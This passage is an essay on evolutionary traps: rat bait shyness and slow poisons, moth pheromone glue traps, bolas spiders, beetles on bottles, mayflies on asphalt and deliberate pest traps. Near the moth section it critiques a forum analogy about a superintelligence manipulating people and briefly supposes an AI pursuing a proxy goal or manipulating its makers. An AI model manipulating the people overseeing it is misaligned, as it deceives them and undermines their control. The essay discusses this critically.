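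The other experiment tested the delay between a taste and illness. In most learning experiments at the time, an animal learned nothing if the consequence came more than a few seconds after the signal. Garcia's rats learned to avoid saccharin even when 75 minutes passed between the drink and the treatment that made them ill. Garcia (1981) later recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes had hardly weakened the aversion, and that two journals had at first rejected the paper. (He described the treatment as an injection of an emetic drug, while Riley and colleagues describe it as radiation.) His group also gave a sweet drink to rats deficient in the vitamin thiamine, then injected them with thiamine. These rats learned to drink more of the sweet solution, and a 30-minute delay again reduced learning only a little. Rats can therefore learn to associate a taste with recovery as well as with illness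 over such delays.

Later work found that rats can learn across longer gaps between eating and illness. Modlinska and Pisula say that rats learn to avoid foods that make them ill up to six hours later. In *Learned taste aversions in rats*, Green and Rachlin let rats drink saccharin solution and then made them ill by spinning them on a turntable. The rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the spinning started as much as nine hours after the drink. The strength of the aversion depended on the number of turns, regardless of the turntable's speed.

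The longest delay over which a rat can connect taste and illness probably depends on how ill it becomes and how distinctive the taste was, so these figures do not mark a sharp limit. Motion sickness is also not the same as poisoning. Still, the delays are all a matter of hours, which is long enough for many harmful foods, because a poison often takes effect as the animal digests its meal. Riley and colleagues argue that natural selection plausibly favoured animals that could learn over such a delay, since they would not keep returning to toxic food.

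### What rats learn from one another

A rat can also learn about food without tasting it. After one rat has eaten, others sniff its mouth and fur and then prefer food with the same smell. They develop this preference only if they smell the food together with a substance that shows the smell comes from another rat, such as carbon disulphide, which rodents breathe out.

Rats generally do not learn to avoid food that a sick companion has eaten, so this does little to spread warnings about poison. *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences* (Kelliher and Munger, 2015) summarises experiments in which researchers fed a rat, made it ill and put it with a healthy one. The healthy rat did not learn to avoid the food. In one of these experiments, the rats that had eaten the food were ill and partly or fully anaesthetised, and the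 healthy rats still came to prefer it.

Modlinska and Pisula say there is no evidence that such aversions pass between rats. Clapperton's review is more cautious. It mentions two studies, from 1980 and 1984, that suggested a rat can learn from a companion's illness to avoid a new flavour, and a later study that failed to find the effect. Failures to find it now outnumber successes, so if the effect exists, it must be weak or unusual.

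A colony can nevertheless pass on its avoidance of a food. *Social factors in the poison avoidance and feeding behavior* describes ten experiments with adult rats and their young. When a colony of wild adults had learned to refuse one of two palatable foods, their pups ate none of it. The pups went on avoiding it after the experimenters moved them to an enclosure away from the adults. Clapperton explains that young rats stay close to adults and eat where they eat, so the adults' food becomes their familiar diet. A pup could then avoid the other food simply because it was new, without knowing anything about poison.

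Learning food preferences from other rats is probably safe most of the time. A rat that comes back from a meal has at least survived it, which is useful information when a poison acts fast. With a slow poison, the rat can come back carrying a lethal dose, and its breath will still make the bait more attractive to other rats.

### Poisons that act over days

Older rat poisons include strychnine, zinc phosphide and sodium fluoroacetate. Many such poisons have obvious effects within a few hours, and rats can learn to link a food to illness that starts well after that. Rats that ate a large first meal died, but rats that took only a sample often recovered and refused the bait.

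Pest controllers got round this by putting out harmless food for several days, until the rats had sampled it, stayed well and begun to eat it freely, and then adding poison. If some rats survived and became bait-shy, the controllers could repeat the process with a different food and a different poison, since the survivors would have learned to avoid only the first food. The method worked, but local authorities often found it too laborious to carry out properly.

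In *The Action of Dicoumarol on Laboratory and Wild Rats*, Armour and Barnett, who worked for the British Ministry of Agriculture and Fisheries, looked for a simpler solution. They considered it pointless to search for stronger poisons and wrote that the main need was for "a poison which does not cause shyness". A chemical company had suggested dicoumarol, an anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting. Animals that eat enough of it die of internal bleeding. It seemed promising because it acted slowly and a single dose did little harm.

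The first tests were on white laboratory rats. Four non-pregnant females ate about 20 grams of the bait in one day and were healthy ten days later. When Armour and Barnett fed rats only the bait, seven other non-pregnant rats died after 9 to 19 days. Pregnant rats died sooner, after 4 to 9 days, with bleeding into the womb.

Modlinska and Pisula date the first anticoagulant rat poisons to the 1940s and a more potent second generation to the 1970s. Frankova, Stejskal and Aulicky (2019) write in *Efficacy of rodenticide baits with decreased concentrations of brodifacoum* that anticoagulants cause fatal bleeding in 4 to 12 days, and that this delay, the poisons' main advantage, keeps rodents from connecting the harm with the food. Some rat populations have since evolved resistance to anticoagulants, which helps them survive the poison but not detect it.

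Calciferols, which are forms of vitamin D, act more slowly than the fast poisons but faster than the anticoagulants. In large amounts they kill by raising the level of calcium in the blood. Klemann, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3)*, gave two groups of ten laboratory rats a choice between plain food and a bait with a low dose of cholecalciferol. A control group had the same choice with no poison in the bait. All three groups ate the bait freely for two days. On the third day the two poisoned groups ate 50 and 62 grams of bait, and the controls ate 208 grams. By the fourth day the poisoned groups were eating almost none.

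The table compares the three kinds of poison. The feeding information in the cholecalciferol column comes from the low-dose trial. The 6 to 9 hour row covers delays over which rats can still learn an aversion.

| Time since the first meal of bait | Fast poison | Cholecalciferol | Anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours | Obvious illness | Normal feeding | Normal feeding |
| 6 to 9 hours | Illness has already begun | Normal feeding | Normal feeding |
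| Within a day | Survivors refuse the bait | First measurable effects on the body | No symptoms |
| Day 3 | Survivors refuse the bait | Rats eat less than a third as much bait as controls | Rats still eat the bait |
| Day 4 onwards | Survivors refuse the bait | Almost no feeding on the bait; a lethal dose kills after some days | Death, usually between days 4 and 12 |

Loss of appetite, rather than bait shyness, may largely explain why the rats ate less cholecalciferol bait. If they had been avoiding only the bait, they could have switched to the plain food beside it. Over the first week, the poisoned males ate 62 grams of plain food, less than the 79 grams the control males ate. The poisoned females ate 93 grams, far too little to replace the bait they had stopped eating.

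Rats can, however, learn from this poison after they recover. *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat* reports evidence of bait shyness in rats given doses too small to kill them. Some of the rats received the poison through a stomach tube, so they could not have tasted it in the bait. The rats responded to the food that had carried the poison, as in Rzóska's experiments. So an illness that takes about a day to develop can still produce an aversion, which is surprising if rats can connect food with illness only over a few hours.

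One possible reason is that a rat eats bait many times, and the delays in the table are measured from the first meal. A rat that falls ill on the third day may have eaten the same bait an hour earlier, which is recent enough for it to link the illness to the bait, even though its first meal was far too long ago. The same is true of anticoagulants, so the usual explanation, that the illness comes too late for the rat to make this link, is incomplete.

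Armour and Barnett's trials support this. At an isolated refuse tip with at least 1,600 rats, seven weeks of dicoumarol bait reduced the population by about three-quarters. Another fourteen weeks with a different food as bait hardly reduced it further. At other sites, changing the food after three weeks slowed the decline in bait consumption, and at one site consumption rose for two weeks. One would expect this if the remaining rats had begun to avoid the first food.

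Armour and Barnett then offered sixteen caged wild rats a choice between plain flour and flour with sugar, and thirteen clearly preferred the sugared flour. For the next three or four days, they added dicoumarol to the sugared flour. The rats then ate only plain flour for six days before getting the original choice again, with no poison. Of the thirteen that had preferred sugared flour, two now clearly preferred plain flour, four more came to prefer it after a few days, and seven still liked the sugared flour but less than before. Of the other three, two now clearly preferred sugared flour and one still preferred plain. Every rat had eaten the poison, so there was no comparison group to show how much preferences would have shifted without it. Taste may also have affected the results, because other wild rats had disliked food containing dicoumarol from the first day. Even so, Armour and Barnett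 concluded that a slow poison could cause a weak, gradual bait shyness, which they had not expected.

The later anticoagulants are so effective because a rat can eat a lethal dose long before it has any reason to stop. Dicoumarol required many meals, so a rat had time to learn to avoid the bait while it could still survive, but brodifacoum requires fewer. Klemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single day with bait containing only 10 milligrams of brodifacoum per kilogram killed every rat, although the rats were resistant to older anticoagulants. Commercial baits contain 25 or 50 milligrams per kilogram.

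Frankova and colleagues showed the same sequence in house mice. They gave 48 mice brodifacoum bait for one day, then removed it. Depending on the bait, the mice ate an average of 12 to 32 times the dose that kills half of a group. All of them died, most often after about five or six days, so learning to avoid the bait on the third day would not have saved them.

Suppose the rat in the earlier example finds bait containing such a poison. It takes its cautious one-gram sample on the first night and feels well. If it then eats 19 grams on each of the next three nights, it will have eaten 58 grams, or nearly six lethal doses, by the time it feels ill, so the small first sample makes almost no difference. Even then, the rat may not blame the bait, which it has eaten for days without feeling ill, because rats connect illness more readily with new foods than with familiar ones.

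Rats eat surplus bait when illness doesn't interrupt them, as field results show. On two German farms, Klemann and colleagues put out bait containing only brodifacoum. Over the whole treatment, the rats ate 6.6 and 4.8 times the amount of oats they had eaten in one day beforehand. On two similar farms, the bait also contained cholecalciferol, which makes rats stop eating, and the figures were 2.7 and 2.9. The treatment removed more than 90 per cent of the rats on all four farms, so the extra bait eaten on the first two was not needed to kill them.

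A preference learned from other animals can survive slow poisoning too. Kelliher and Munger let mice smell a food flavour together with uroguanylin, a substance in rodent urine and droppings that has the same effect as the carbon disulphide on rodents' breath. When the mice were then offered two foods containing warfarin, another anticoagulant, they preferred the one with the flavour they had smelled. The next day, mice in a further test still chose that food with warfarin over a ginger-flavoured food without it, by about three to one. Other mice still showed the preference on the fifth day, though by then they were eating less than a third as much as before and some were visibly ill. The experiment used mice rather than rats and did not include a real companion, but it suggests that such a preference does not quickly disappear when the food is poisonous.

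In the cholecalciferol trial, bait made up more than 90 per cent of what the rats ate on the first day, although plain food was available beside it. If rats also choose a lethal bait over safe food, the bait meets the preference requirement in Robertson and Blumstein's definition of a severe evolutionary trap. Lamps have not clearly met this requirement. The wild rats in Armour and Barnett's cages mostly chose the plain food, so not every poisoned bait meets it either.

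Pest controllers and chemists had seen that rats recover from a small dose of a fast poison and then refuse the bait, so they looked for substances that cause no illness until the rat has eaten enough to die. When cholecalciferol made rats stop eating too early, manufacturers raised the concentration so that rats would eat a lethal dose before they stopped. Others have proposed enclosing poisons in tiny capsules to delay the symptoms. The rat's rule works when a harmful food causes illness within hours and a small sample is survivable. Slow poisons delay the illness, so a rat can sample the bait, wait, feel well and still eat a lethal dose.

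## Male moths and pheromone glue traps

A male moth reaches a glue trap by following what would normally be the scent of a female. Unlike an insect circling a lamp, he steers towards the source of what he senses. The first contact holds him, so he can't test the trap the way a rat can nibble a bait and wait before eating more.

### How the scent guides a male

In most moth species, the female sits still and releases a sex pheromone into the wind, a behavior biologists call "calling", and the males fly in search of her. According to *Moth-inspired navigation algorithm in a turbulent odor plume from a pulsating source*, a male must arrive before the female stops calling and before a rival finds her.

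The scent is usually a blend of several compounds. In the webbing clothes moth (*Tineola bisselliella*), whose larvae eat wool and fur, it consists mainly of koiganal I and koiganal II. The proportions of the two affect how strongly the blend attracts males (Arnault, Decoux and colleagues, 2012, *Comparison in vitro and in vivo efficiencies of three attractant products*). According to *What Can We Learn from Dissecting Tortricid Females*, chemists have found nine compounds in the gland of the female codling moth (*Cydia pomonella*), whose larvae tunnel into apples, but test results conflict on how many of them matter. In one flight-tunnel study, the blend attracted males no better than its main ingredient, codlemone, did alone. In another, a blend of five compounds seemed to do better.

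Males detect these compounds with receptors on their antennae. The wind tears the scent plume into thin, twisted filaments separated by clean air, so a male cannot simply fly towards stronger scent. Ten metres from a female, he may smell a strong puff, then nothing, then another puff, and the strength of any one puff is a poor guide to her direction.

A male moth relies on the wind to find the source of a scent. *Behavioral algorithms and neural mechanisms underlying odor-modulated locomotion in insects* describes how many flying and walking insects surge upwind when they meet a scent and cast, or sweep from side to side across the wind, when they lose it. *Spatial memory-based behaviors for locating sources of odor plumes* adds that moths zigzag across the plume while they can still smell it. When they lose the scent, most species widen these sweeps and stop moving upwind, or drift back,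 until they find it again.

The sequence is especially clear in the silkmoth, which walks to the female. After a single puff of pheromone, it moves straight ahead for about half a second, then zigzags and turns in loops. Another puff during the straight run restarts it, so frequent puffs produce a nearly straight path. *Stimulus duration encoding occurs early in the moth olfactory pathway* reports that flying males find a pulsing source more reliably than a steady one, and mentions experiments in which almond moths received pulses of 130 milliseconds with gaps of 83 milliseconds. The receptor neurons keep firing after a very short puff, which probably helps the brain register it.

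*A Challenge for a Male Noctuid Moth?* reports that male tobacco budworm moths following pheromone in a wind tunnel advanced upwind at about 27 centimetres per second. At that speed, a male would need about six minutes to cover 100 metres. Adding the scent of a whole plant to the plume did not change the males' flight pattern or the number that reached the source.

*Unexpected plant odor responses in a moth pheromone system* reports another wind-tunnel experiment, in which male black cutworm moths (*Agrotis ipsilon*) came close to a scent source only when it released pheromone. With no scent in the tunnel, 56 per cent of the males took off, but none reached the upwind end. Heptanal, a plant scent, got 79 per cent into the air at the higher of two doses, and pheromone got 96 per cent into the air.

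### What a glue trap copies

A moth glue trap is a sticky piece of card or plastic with a lure that slowly releases synthetic pheromone. *Combined Effects of Mating Disruption, Insecticides, and the Sterile Insect Technique* describes the trap that apple growers in New Zealand use, a plastic tent with a sticky base of 19 by 18 centimetres. They hang it about three metres up, bait it with a piece of rubber containing one milligram of codlemone, and change the lure every six weeks. Household traps work the same way but are often just a folded card that stands on a shelf.

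The lure releases the same molecules as a female, so the receptors on the male's antennae respond to both in the same way. He smells a female long before he could see or touch her, so from a distance he has only the scent to follow. Following it normally led his ancestors to a mate, and a male who stopped to check would often have lost her to another male.

A male moth might notice something wrong in the last few centimetres, where there is scent but no female. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* cites some evidence that male codling moths expect to find a whole female at the end of the plume. So a male may have a cue for telling a lure from a female at close range, but by then he is beside the glue or on it.

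The copy also has to be reasonably good. Liu, Xu and Zhang (2016), in *The optimal sex pheromone release rate for trapping the codling moth*, compared lures that released codlemone at different rates. Lures releasing about 18 to 30 micrograms a week caught the most moths, an average of 1.07 per trap per week. Weaker lures caught 51 per cent as many, and stronger ones 41 per cent. This suggests that males don't simply follow the strongest scent.

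Liu and most others who test traps compare lures with one another or with empty traps, so their results cannot show whether males prefer a good lure to a real female. A glue trap might therefore be a severe evolutionary trap in Robertson and Blumstein's sense, in which males prefer the worse option, or only an equal-preference trap, in which they cannot tell the worse option from the better.

### Can one trap clear a house in a day?

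A 2023 post on an internet forum where people discuss AI risk used the moth trap as an analogy for superintelligent AI. The writer claimed that a cheap strip of sticky paper kills three-quarters of the moths in a house in less than a day.

This is very unlikely because, as the post itself mentions, the lure attracts only males. If males and females are equally common, a trap that caught every male would remove half of the adults. It would also leave the larvae, which do all the damage, since adult clothes moths cannot eat.

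Even in a small enclosed space, traps usually miss many of the males. Cox, Pinniger and Mueller, in *Monitoring Populations of the Webbing Clothes Moth, Tineola bisselliella, Using Pheromone Lures*, released clothes moths at the bottom of flight chambers with a baited sticky trap hanging at the top. After 18 hours in the dark, the traps had caught fewer than 5 per cent of the moths from a strain that had lived in a British laboratory for many years, and an American laboratory strain gave similar results. The traps caught just over 25 per cent of moths recently collected from an infested costume store, which would be about half of the males if half of the moths released were female.

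The most favourable result comes from Arnault and colleagues, who tested three commercial products in a closed arena with four arms. They released 15 moths at a time and counted the catch after 24 hours. In a further test with 55 moths, the best product caught 42 per cent of all the moths and 71 per cent of the males, so either males outnumbered females or the trap also caught a few females. The moths in the main runs were one to four days old, and the arena had no wool, no furniture and few hiding places, so a trap in a real bedroom would probably catch a smaller share.

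Trials in buildings lasted months. At the end of June 1994, Cox and colleagues set out pairs of traps, one with a lure and one without, in the severely infested five-floor costume store that had supplied the wild moths. By mid-November the baited traps had caught 740 moths and the others 38. The baited traps averaged 123 moths each over about twenty weeks, or roughly six a week. Catches stayed high until the weather turned cold, which suggests that the traps had not removed most of the moths on the first day.

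The same team ran a trial at the Field Museum in Chicago, where moths were much scarcer. Traps baited with both koiganals caught about 0.4 moths each per week and traps baited with koiganal I alone caught about 0.2, while the unbaited traps caught two moths in six months. One of the two copied compounds was therefore enough to deceive some males.

Arnault and colleagues also tested their three products in large storage rooms at the Mobilier National in Paris, which looks after the French state's historic furniture. The best product caught three to six times as many moths as the others over four months, but its catch fell as the lure ran down. All three products released most of their scent in the first 40 days, and were releasing much less by day 60 and almost none by day 90. A clothes moth takes 80 to 150 days to develop, so many moths from eggs laid the day a trap goes up will become adults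 after the lure has faded. Arnault and colleagues concluded that none of the products was good enough to reduce the damage.

The museum guidance *Pheromone traps*, from What's Eating Your Collection, says that catching males can help to prevent breeding, but usually only if the traps are used for a long time. Curators mainly use them to find out where the moths are. For instance, the large catch at one position in the costume store allowed staff to treat that area and use less pesticide elsewhere.

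The 2023 post describes about a dozen live moths stuck to the writer's own trap. The trap worked, but nobody counted the moths that stayed away, so the dozen could have been nearly all of the males or a small fraction of them.

### Why catching most of the males may not be enough

One male can often mate with several females. Suppose a house contains 100 males and 100 females, and each male can mate with five females. Twenty males are then enough for all the females, so a trap has to catch more than 80 males before any female must go unmated. If it caught 71 per cent of the males, as in the arena, the remaining 29 could still mate with all 100 females.

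If each male can mate with k females, the trap must catch more than a fraction 1 − 1/k of the males to leave any females unmated. The threshold is 50 per cent if each male can mate with two females, and zero if he can mate only once. This assumes that the surviving males find all the females in time. In practice, some females may go unmated at lower catch rates, or mate late and lay fewer eggs. But some trapped males will already have mated, and a single mated female clothes moth can lay up to 250 eggs.

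The traps also have to compete with real females. If each of T traps attracts males as strongly as one of F calling females, the share of males that reach a trap first is

T / (T + F)

With ten traps and ten calling females, half of the males reach a trap first. With ten traps and 1,000 females, only one male in 101 does. Catching more than 80 per cent of males before they reach any female would require more than four traps per female.

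| Calling females | Males reaching one of 10 traps first | Traps needed to get more than 80% of males first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | More than 40 |
| 100 | 9% | More than 400 |
| 1,000 | 1% | More than 4,000 |

The same set of traps may therefore suppress a small infestation and hardly affect a large one. *Potential of Mass Trapping for Long-Term Pest Management and Eradication* (El-Sayed, Suckling and colleagues, 2006), a review of trapping programmes, similarly concludes that the method has good potential against sparse, isolated pest populations. The 2023 post also concedes that enough moths would overwhelm the writer's traps.

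Real lures may attract more males than a female does. Yamanaka (2006), in *Mating-disruption or mass-trapping?*, modelled the fall webworm moth. Based on earlier field studies, he assumed that a female's scent reaches about 10 metres and a lure's about 148 metres, so a lure covers about 220 times the area. If attraction increased in proportion to area, ten lures would compete like 2,200 females, and with 1,000 real females calling, 69 per cent of males would reach a trap first. This is far better than 1 per cent but still below the 80 per cent threshold. The figure is rough because the two distances come from different studies and a male that smells both a lure and a female may choose either.

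Yamanaka's model revises one that Knipling and McGuire published in 1966, which used a similar competition formula. Critics had objected that the formula works only while males and unmated females are about equally common, a balance that trapping and mating soon change. In the revised model, mating fell much further when the lure attracted more males, but not when the trap held more of the males it attracted. One likely reason is that a male investigating a lure isn't mating, whether or not he gets stuck.

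Many growers therefore leave out the glue and fill the air with synthetic pheromone, a method called mating disruption. Wijayaratne and Burks (2020), in *Persistence of Mating Suppression of the Indian Meal Moth Plodia Interpunctella*, tested it on a common pest of stored food. Two hours near a commercial dispenser suppressed mating for the rest of a ten-hour night, even without further exposure. The added pheromone also affects traps. *Improved Monitoring of Grapholita molesta* reports that in orchards infested with the oriental fruit moth where growers were using mating disruption, traps with a sex-pheromone lure caught moths in only 13 of 24 trials.

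Experts disagree about whether mass trapping or mating disruption works better. *Latest Developments in Insect Sex Pheromone Research and Its Application* argues that traps work better than disruption with the same number of scent sources, because a trap removes a male for good and disruption only delays him. Yamanaka found that the two work equally well if the lure is efficient, in which case the traps are an unnecessary expense. He also notes that mass trapping has seldom succeeded against moths. The clearest successes have been against tropical weevils, which breed slowly and have pheromones that attract both sexes.

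### Spiders that smell like moths

Bolas spiders caught male moths with copied pheromone long before people did. A bolas spider hangs a drop of glue on a silk thread instead of spinning a web, and it releases a scent. Females of the American genus *Mastophora* make many of the compounds in the pheromone of the bristly cutworm moth, in similar proportions. A male moth flies upwind to the spider and sticks to the drop if he comes close enough.

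The spiders change the proportions of their scent during the night, which lets them catch males of different species. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* reports that about 90 per cent of the moths they capture are males of the species whose scent they are copying.

After attracting a moth, the spider still has to hold it. A moth's body is covered in loose scales that peel off on an ordinary web, letting the moth escape. *Behavior and Bioadhesives* explains that ordinary web glue cannot get through the water-repellent scales, but that bolas spiders and their relatives have evolved glue that holds moths. A South African species, *Cladomelea akermani*, usually puts two drops of glue on its line and whirls it about twice a second. *Mechanics of the Prey Capture Technique* suggests that the spider whirls the line to cover a wider space because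 moths don't fly directly to it.

Male moths have therefore long lived with spiders that mimic the females' scent, and they still follow that scent. This is probably because the spiders catch too few males to outweigh the matings gained by following it, though heavy trapping could in time favour males that respond differently.

### The lesson the 2023 post draws

The 2023 post is more about the difference in knowledge between a person and a moth than about pest control. People worked out which molecules attract male moths, so they can kill one with a little glue and card, without chasing it. The moth cannot understand the trap or the reason for it. The post argues that an artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people, would have the same advantage over us and could find equally small triggers in human minds.

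Moths show that such triggers can exist. A few micrograms of codlemone a week will attract a male to a piece of plastic, and he cannot learn from the mistake. But the trap works because male moths depend unusually strongly on one signal, and this is not evidence that people have a comparable weakness.

People also needed more than general intelligence to find the trigger. Chemists had to analyse the scent, and pest researchers had to try lures on many moths. In Cox and colleagues' first chamber tests, the lure seemed barely to work, but later tests on wild moths showed otherwise. Bolas spiders evolved the same trick without understanding moths, so a successful trap isn't in itself evidence of a much superior mind. Controlling one male also doesn't mean controlling a population, as the trapping trials and the two calculations show.

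In the post's analogy, people are the moths and the AI sets the trap. The argument about proxy goals concerns a different danger, in which the AI is in the moth's position because it keeps following a proxy that no longer leads to the intended result. This can happen without anyone setting a trap, and the AI need not be cleverer than people. A superintelligence that pursued exactly the goal its makers intended might still be able to manipulate them, while a system that pursued the wrong goal might be too weak to manipulate anyone.

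## Accidental mismatch and deliberate exploitation

Growers put a scent in glue traps to attract male moths, whereas people who light candles rarely mean to kill insects. Both can still be evolutionary traps, because the term is defined by the animal's response and the harm that response does to it. But someone who sets a trap on purpose can keep changing it until it works, so an animal's past success with a rule of thumb is a poor guide to how well the rule will work in the future.

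### What a researcher has to show

A researcher who suspects a trap has to identify the cue that the animals respond to and also, as Robertson and Blumstein require, compare the bad option with the alternatives. A poor pond is a trap if animals settle there and pass over a good one nearby, but if no other pond is within reach, settling there may be the best they can do.

Robertson and colleagues describe several ways that traps arise. People may lower the value of an option without changing its cues. For example, endangered bark beetles lay eggs in piles of felled timber that later go to the sawmill. The beetles can't tell this in advance, so this is an equal-preference trap. People may also make a poor option more attractive than a good one, which produces a severe trap. Logging can do both by leaving abrupt forest edges that attract certain birds as well as the predators that raid their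 nests.

A poor option often attracts an animal more than a better one because it carries an exaggerated version of a natural cue. Biologists call such a cue a supernormal stimulus, and it sets off an abnormally strong response. It is a trap only if that response harms the animal.

Robertson argues in *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* that entirely new signals can create traps by appealing to hidden preferences. Female zebra finches, for example, prefer males that experimenters have given a crest of white feathers, possibly because wild females like to line their nests with white feathers.

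A bad option that animals prefer (a severe trap) should do more damage than one they merely fail to avoid (an equal-preference trap). Robertson and colleagues tested this by pooling 32 sets of results from 27 papers on accidental traps. On average, the traps lowered survival or reproduction by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The average was higher for severe traps than for equal-preference traps, and they treat this as confirmation, but the margins of error overlap. The evidence is firmer that a trap's origin matters, since traps that arose only because cues became more attractive did significantly more harm than the others.

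### Beetles on beer bottles

The giant jewel beetle is the usual example of a severe trap, but the original evidence is slight. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females (Crew, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). In 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, two biologists saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggested that the bumps on the glass helped attract the males by reflecting light much as the females' dimpled wing covers do.

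The two biologists then placed four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted them, according to KUNC's *the love that dared not speak its name* (2013). The males stayed until the biologists removed them. One held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne explained that male beetles evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find because bigger females carry more eggs. A bottle is bigger than any female, which would make it a supernormal stimulus. Rentz added that ants dragged males off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

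The four-bottle test shows that bottles attract males, but it included no females for the males to choose instead. The harm to the beetles is also only partly known. Ants certainly killed some males, but Gwynne said only that the females were "probably losing mates". Robertson and Blumstein report that the bottles later lost their bumps. Gwynne had written to the brewery about the beetles but received no answer, and he could not confirm a television programme's claim that the brewery had changed the design because of the beetles.

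### Mayflies on asphalt

The evidence is much better for the cue that brings mayflies to asphalt roads. Light reflected off smooth water is partly polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, in this case horizontally. Many water insects use this light to find water. Dark, smooth asphalt polarises light in the same way, even when dry.

In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (1998), Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics studied six mayfly species at a mountain creek near Budapest, within a few metres of a road. The mayflies swarmed, mated and laid eggs on the road just as they did at the creek. To find out why, the team laid sheets of different materials on the asphalt and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening, a total of 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic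 and 4 on aluminium foil.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings by swarming mayflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Very many |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Many on smooth, dark patches |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | Some |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Very few |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Very few |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | Very few |
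| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Very few |

Neither darkness nor warmth can explain the result, because the black plastic and the matt black cloth were about equally dark and all the sheets were at the same temperature. The swarm of mayflies followed the black plastic when the team lifted it and moved it slowly, keeping it level, but ignored it when they held it upright, which stopped it reflecting horizontally polarised light.

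The cost is clear as well. A female's egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg on the road dies.

However, these tests compared sheets on the road with one another, not the road with the creek. After mating, some females flew to the water and others to the asphalt. The creek's surface was rippled and partly shaded, so its polarisation varied from patch to patch, whereas the asphalt reflected strongly and evenly. The road may therefore look more like water to a mayfly than the creek does. Robertson and colleagues describe such surfaces as supernormally attractive and say that water insects prefer them to nearby rivers and lakes. That is plausible at this creek, but the 1998 experiments show only that mayflies fail to avoid the road.

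### How reliable a cue has to be

Whether an animal does well to follow a cue depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on how often the cue is right. Suppose the cue is right with probability p. The animal gains B if it responds and the cue is right, loses C if it responds and the cue is wrong, and gains nothing by ignoring the cue. Responding pays on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

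p > C / (B + C)

If a mistake loses the animal 20 times what a success gains (B = 1, C = 20), the break-even reliability is 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability, the animal gains an average of 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 per response. At 90 per cent, it loses an average of 1.10, even though the cue is usually right.

A small change in the surroundings can turn a rule of thumb's net gain into a net loss. Suppose a rule works 99 per cent of the time, and the animal gains 1 unit from each good encounter and loses 20 from each bad one. Over 99 good encounters and one bad one, it gains 99 units and loses 20. With four more bad encounters, it still gains 99 but loses 100.

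When mistakes do little harm, an animal can rely on a much less accurate cue. Gwynne told Live Science that males can occasionally make mating errors because sperm takes little to produce. If a mistaken mating attempt loses a male a tenth of what a real one gains him, he should try whenever the chance of a real female is above 9 per cent. This would explain why males are so undiscriminating. The calculation changes when there are ants at the bottle, because a male that dies there loses all his future matings.

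The model can also include what the animal could do instead. If ignoring the cue lets it take an alternative worth A on average, responding is better only if p > (A + C) / (B + C). The better the alternative, the more reliable the cue has to be, so a mayfly that mistakes a road for water loses more when there is a creek beside the road than when no water is in reach.

Reliability should be measured on the options the animal actually chooses. Suppose one object in every hundred is a trap, and a male sees ten objects at a time. If the traps look just like females, he picks one of the ten more or less at random and is right 99 per cent of the time. If a trap looks better than any female and he always picks the best-looking object, he is right only when none of the ten is a trap. The chance of that is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 per cent. With the same B and C as before, he goes from an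 average gain of 0.79 to an average loss of about 1.01, even though the number of traps has not changed. The loss comes from his choosiness, which served him well among real females.

### Traps that people set on purpose

Candles and asphalt roads mislead insects by accident, but poisoned bait and glue traps are made by opponents who have studied how the animal's rule works and benefit when it fails. Robertson and colleagues similarly distinguish accidental traps, which are not communication because nobody is sending a signal, from traps used on purpose, which can become deception. In their 2017 review, they argue that wildlife managers could control pests better by setting evolutionary traps deliberately, and they describe several cases in which people had already done so.

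The most striking example is the removal of more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Ground and aerial hunting eliminated about 99 per cent of them, but the last few were very hard to find. Managers therefore fitted captured females with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" joined other goats, which hunters then found by following the signal and shot. Later the managers sterilised the collared females and used hormones to keep them in heat, so that even wary males came to them. The review calls the ordinary Judas goat an equal-preference trap and the hormone-treated one a severe trap.

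Cane toads, an invasive pest, have a toxin that prompts their tadpoles to eat the eggs and young of their own species. Researchers deliberately created a supernormal stimulus by adding unnaturally high concentrations of the toxin to a pond, and found that the tadpoles ate as many eggs and young as they could. Other researchers identified the plant scents that attract stem-boring moths, then looked for plants that give off many of these scents but cannot support the larvae. Farmers can grow such plants around a food crop to draw the moths away.

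Chironomids, a family of midges, choose where to lay their eggs partly by polarised reflections, the same cue that misleads mayflies. *Reflected polarization leads chironomids oviposition habitat selection* (2015) proposes altering those reflections to reduce midge numbers and limit the spread of cholera.

The review also advises managers on how to stop animals from learning or evolving to avoid a trap. They can combine several cues, or alternate cues over time and between places so that the animals have less chance to learn. They can also target behaviour with little genetic variation, which is slow to evolve. A pest controller who sees rats refusing a bait changes the bait, but a road doesn't change in response to the animals it misleads. If some mayflies began to avoid asphalt, the road would go on reflecting light as before, and their descendants would have a better rule for the same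 problem.

An accidental trap can be as destructive as a deliberate one, or more so. A road can destroy thousands of eggs without anyone intending it, while a trap designed to catch moths may leave most of an infestation alive.

### How far Goodhart's law fits the animals

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that treats its number of publications as a proxy for good research. Research improves at first, but staff time is limited, and eventually the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper.

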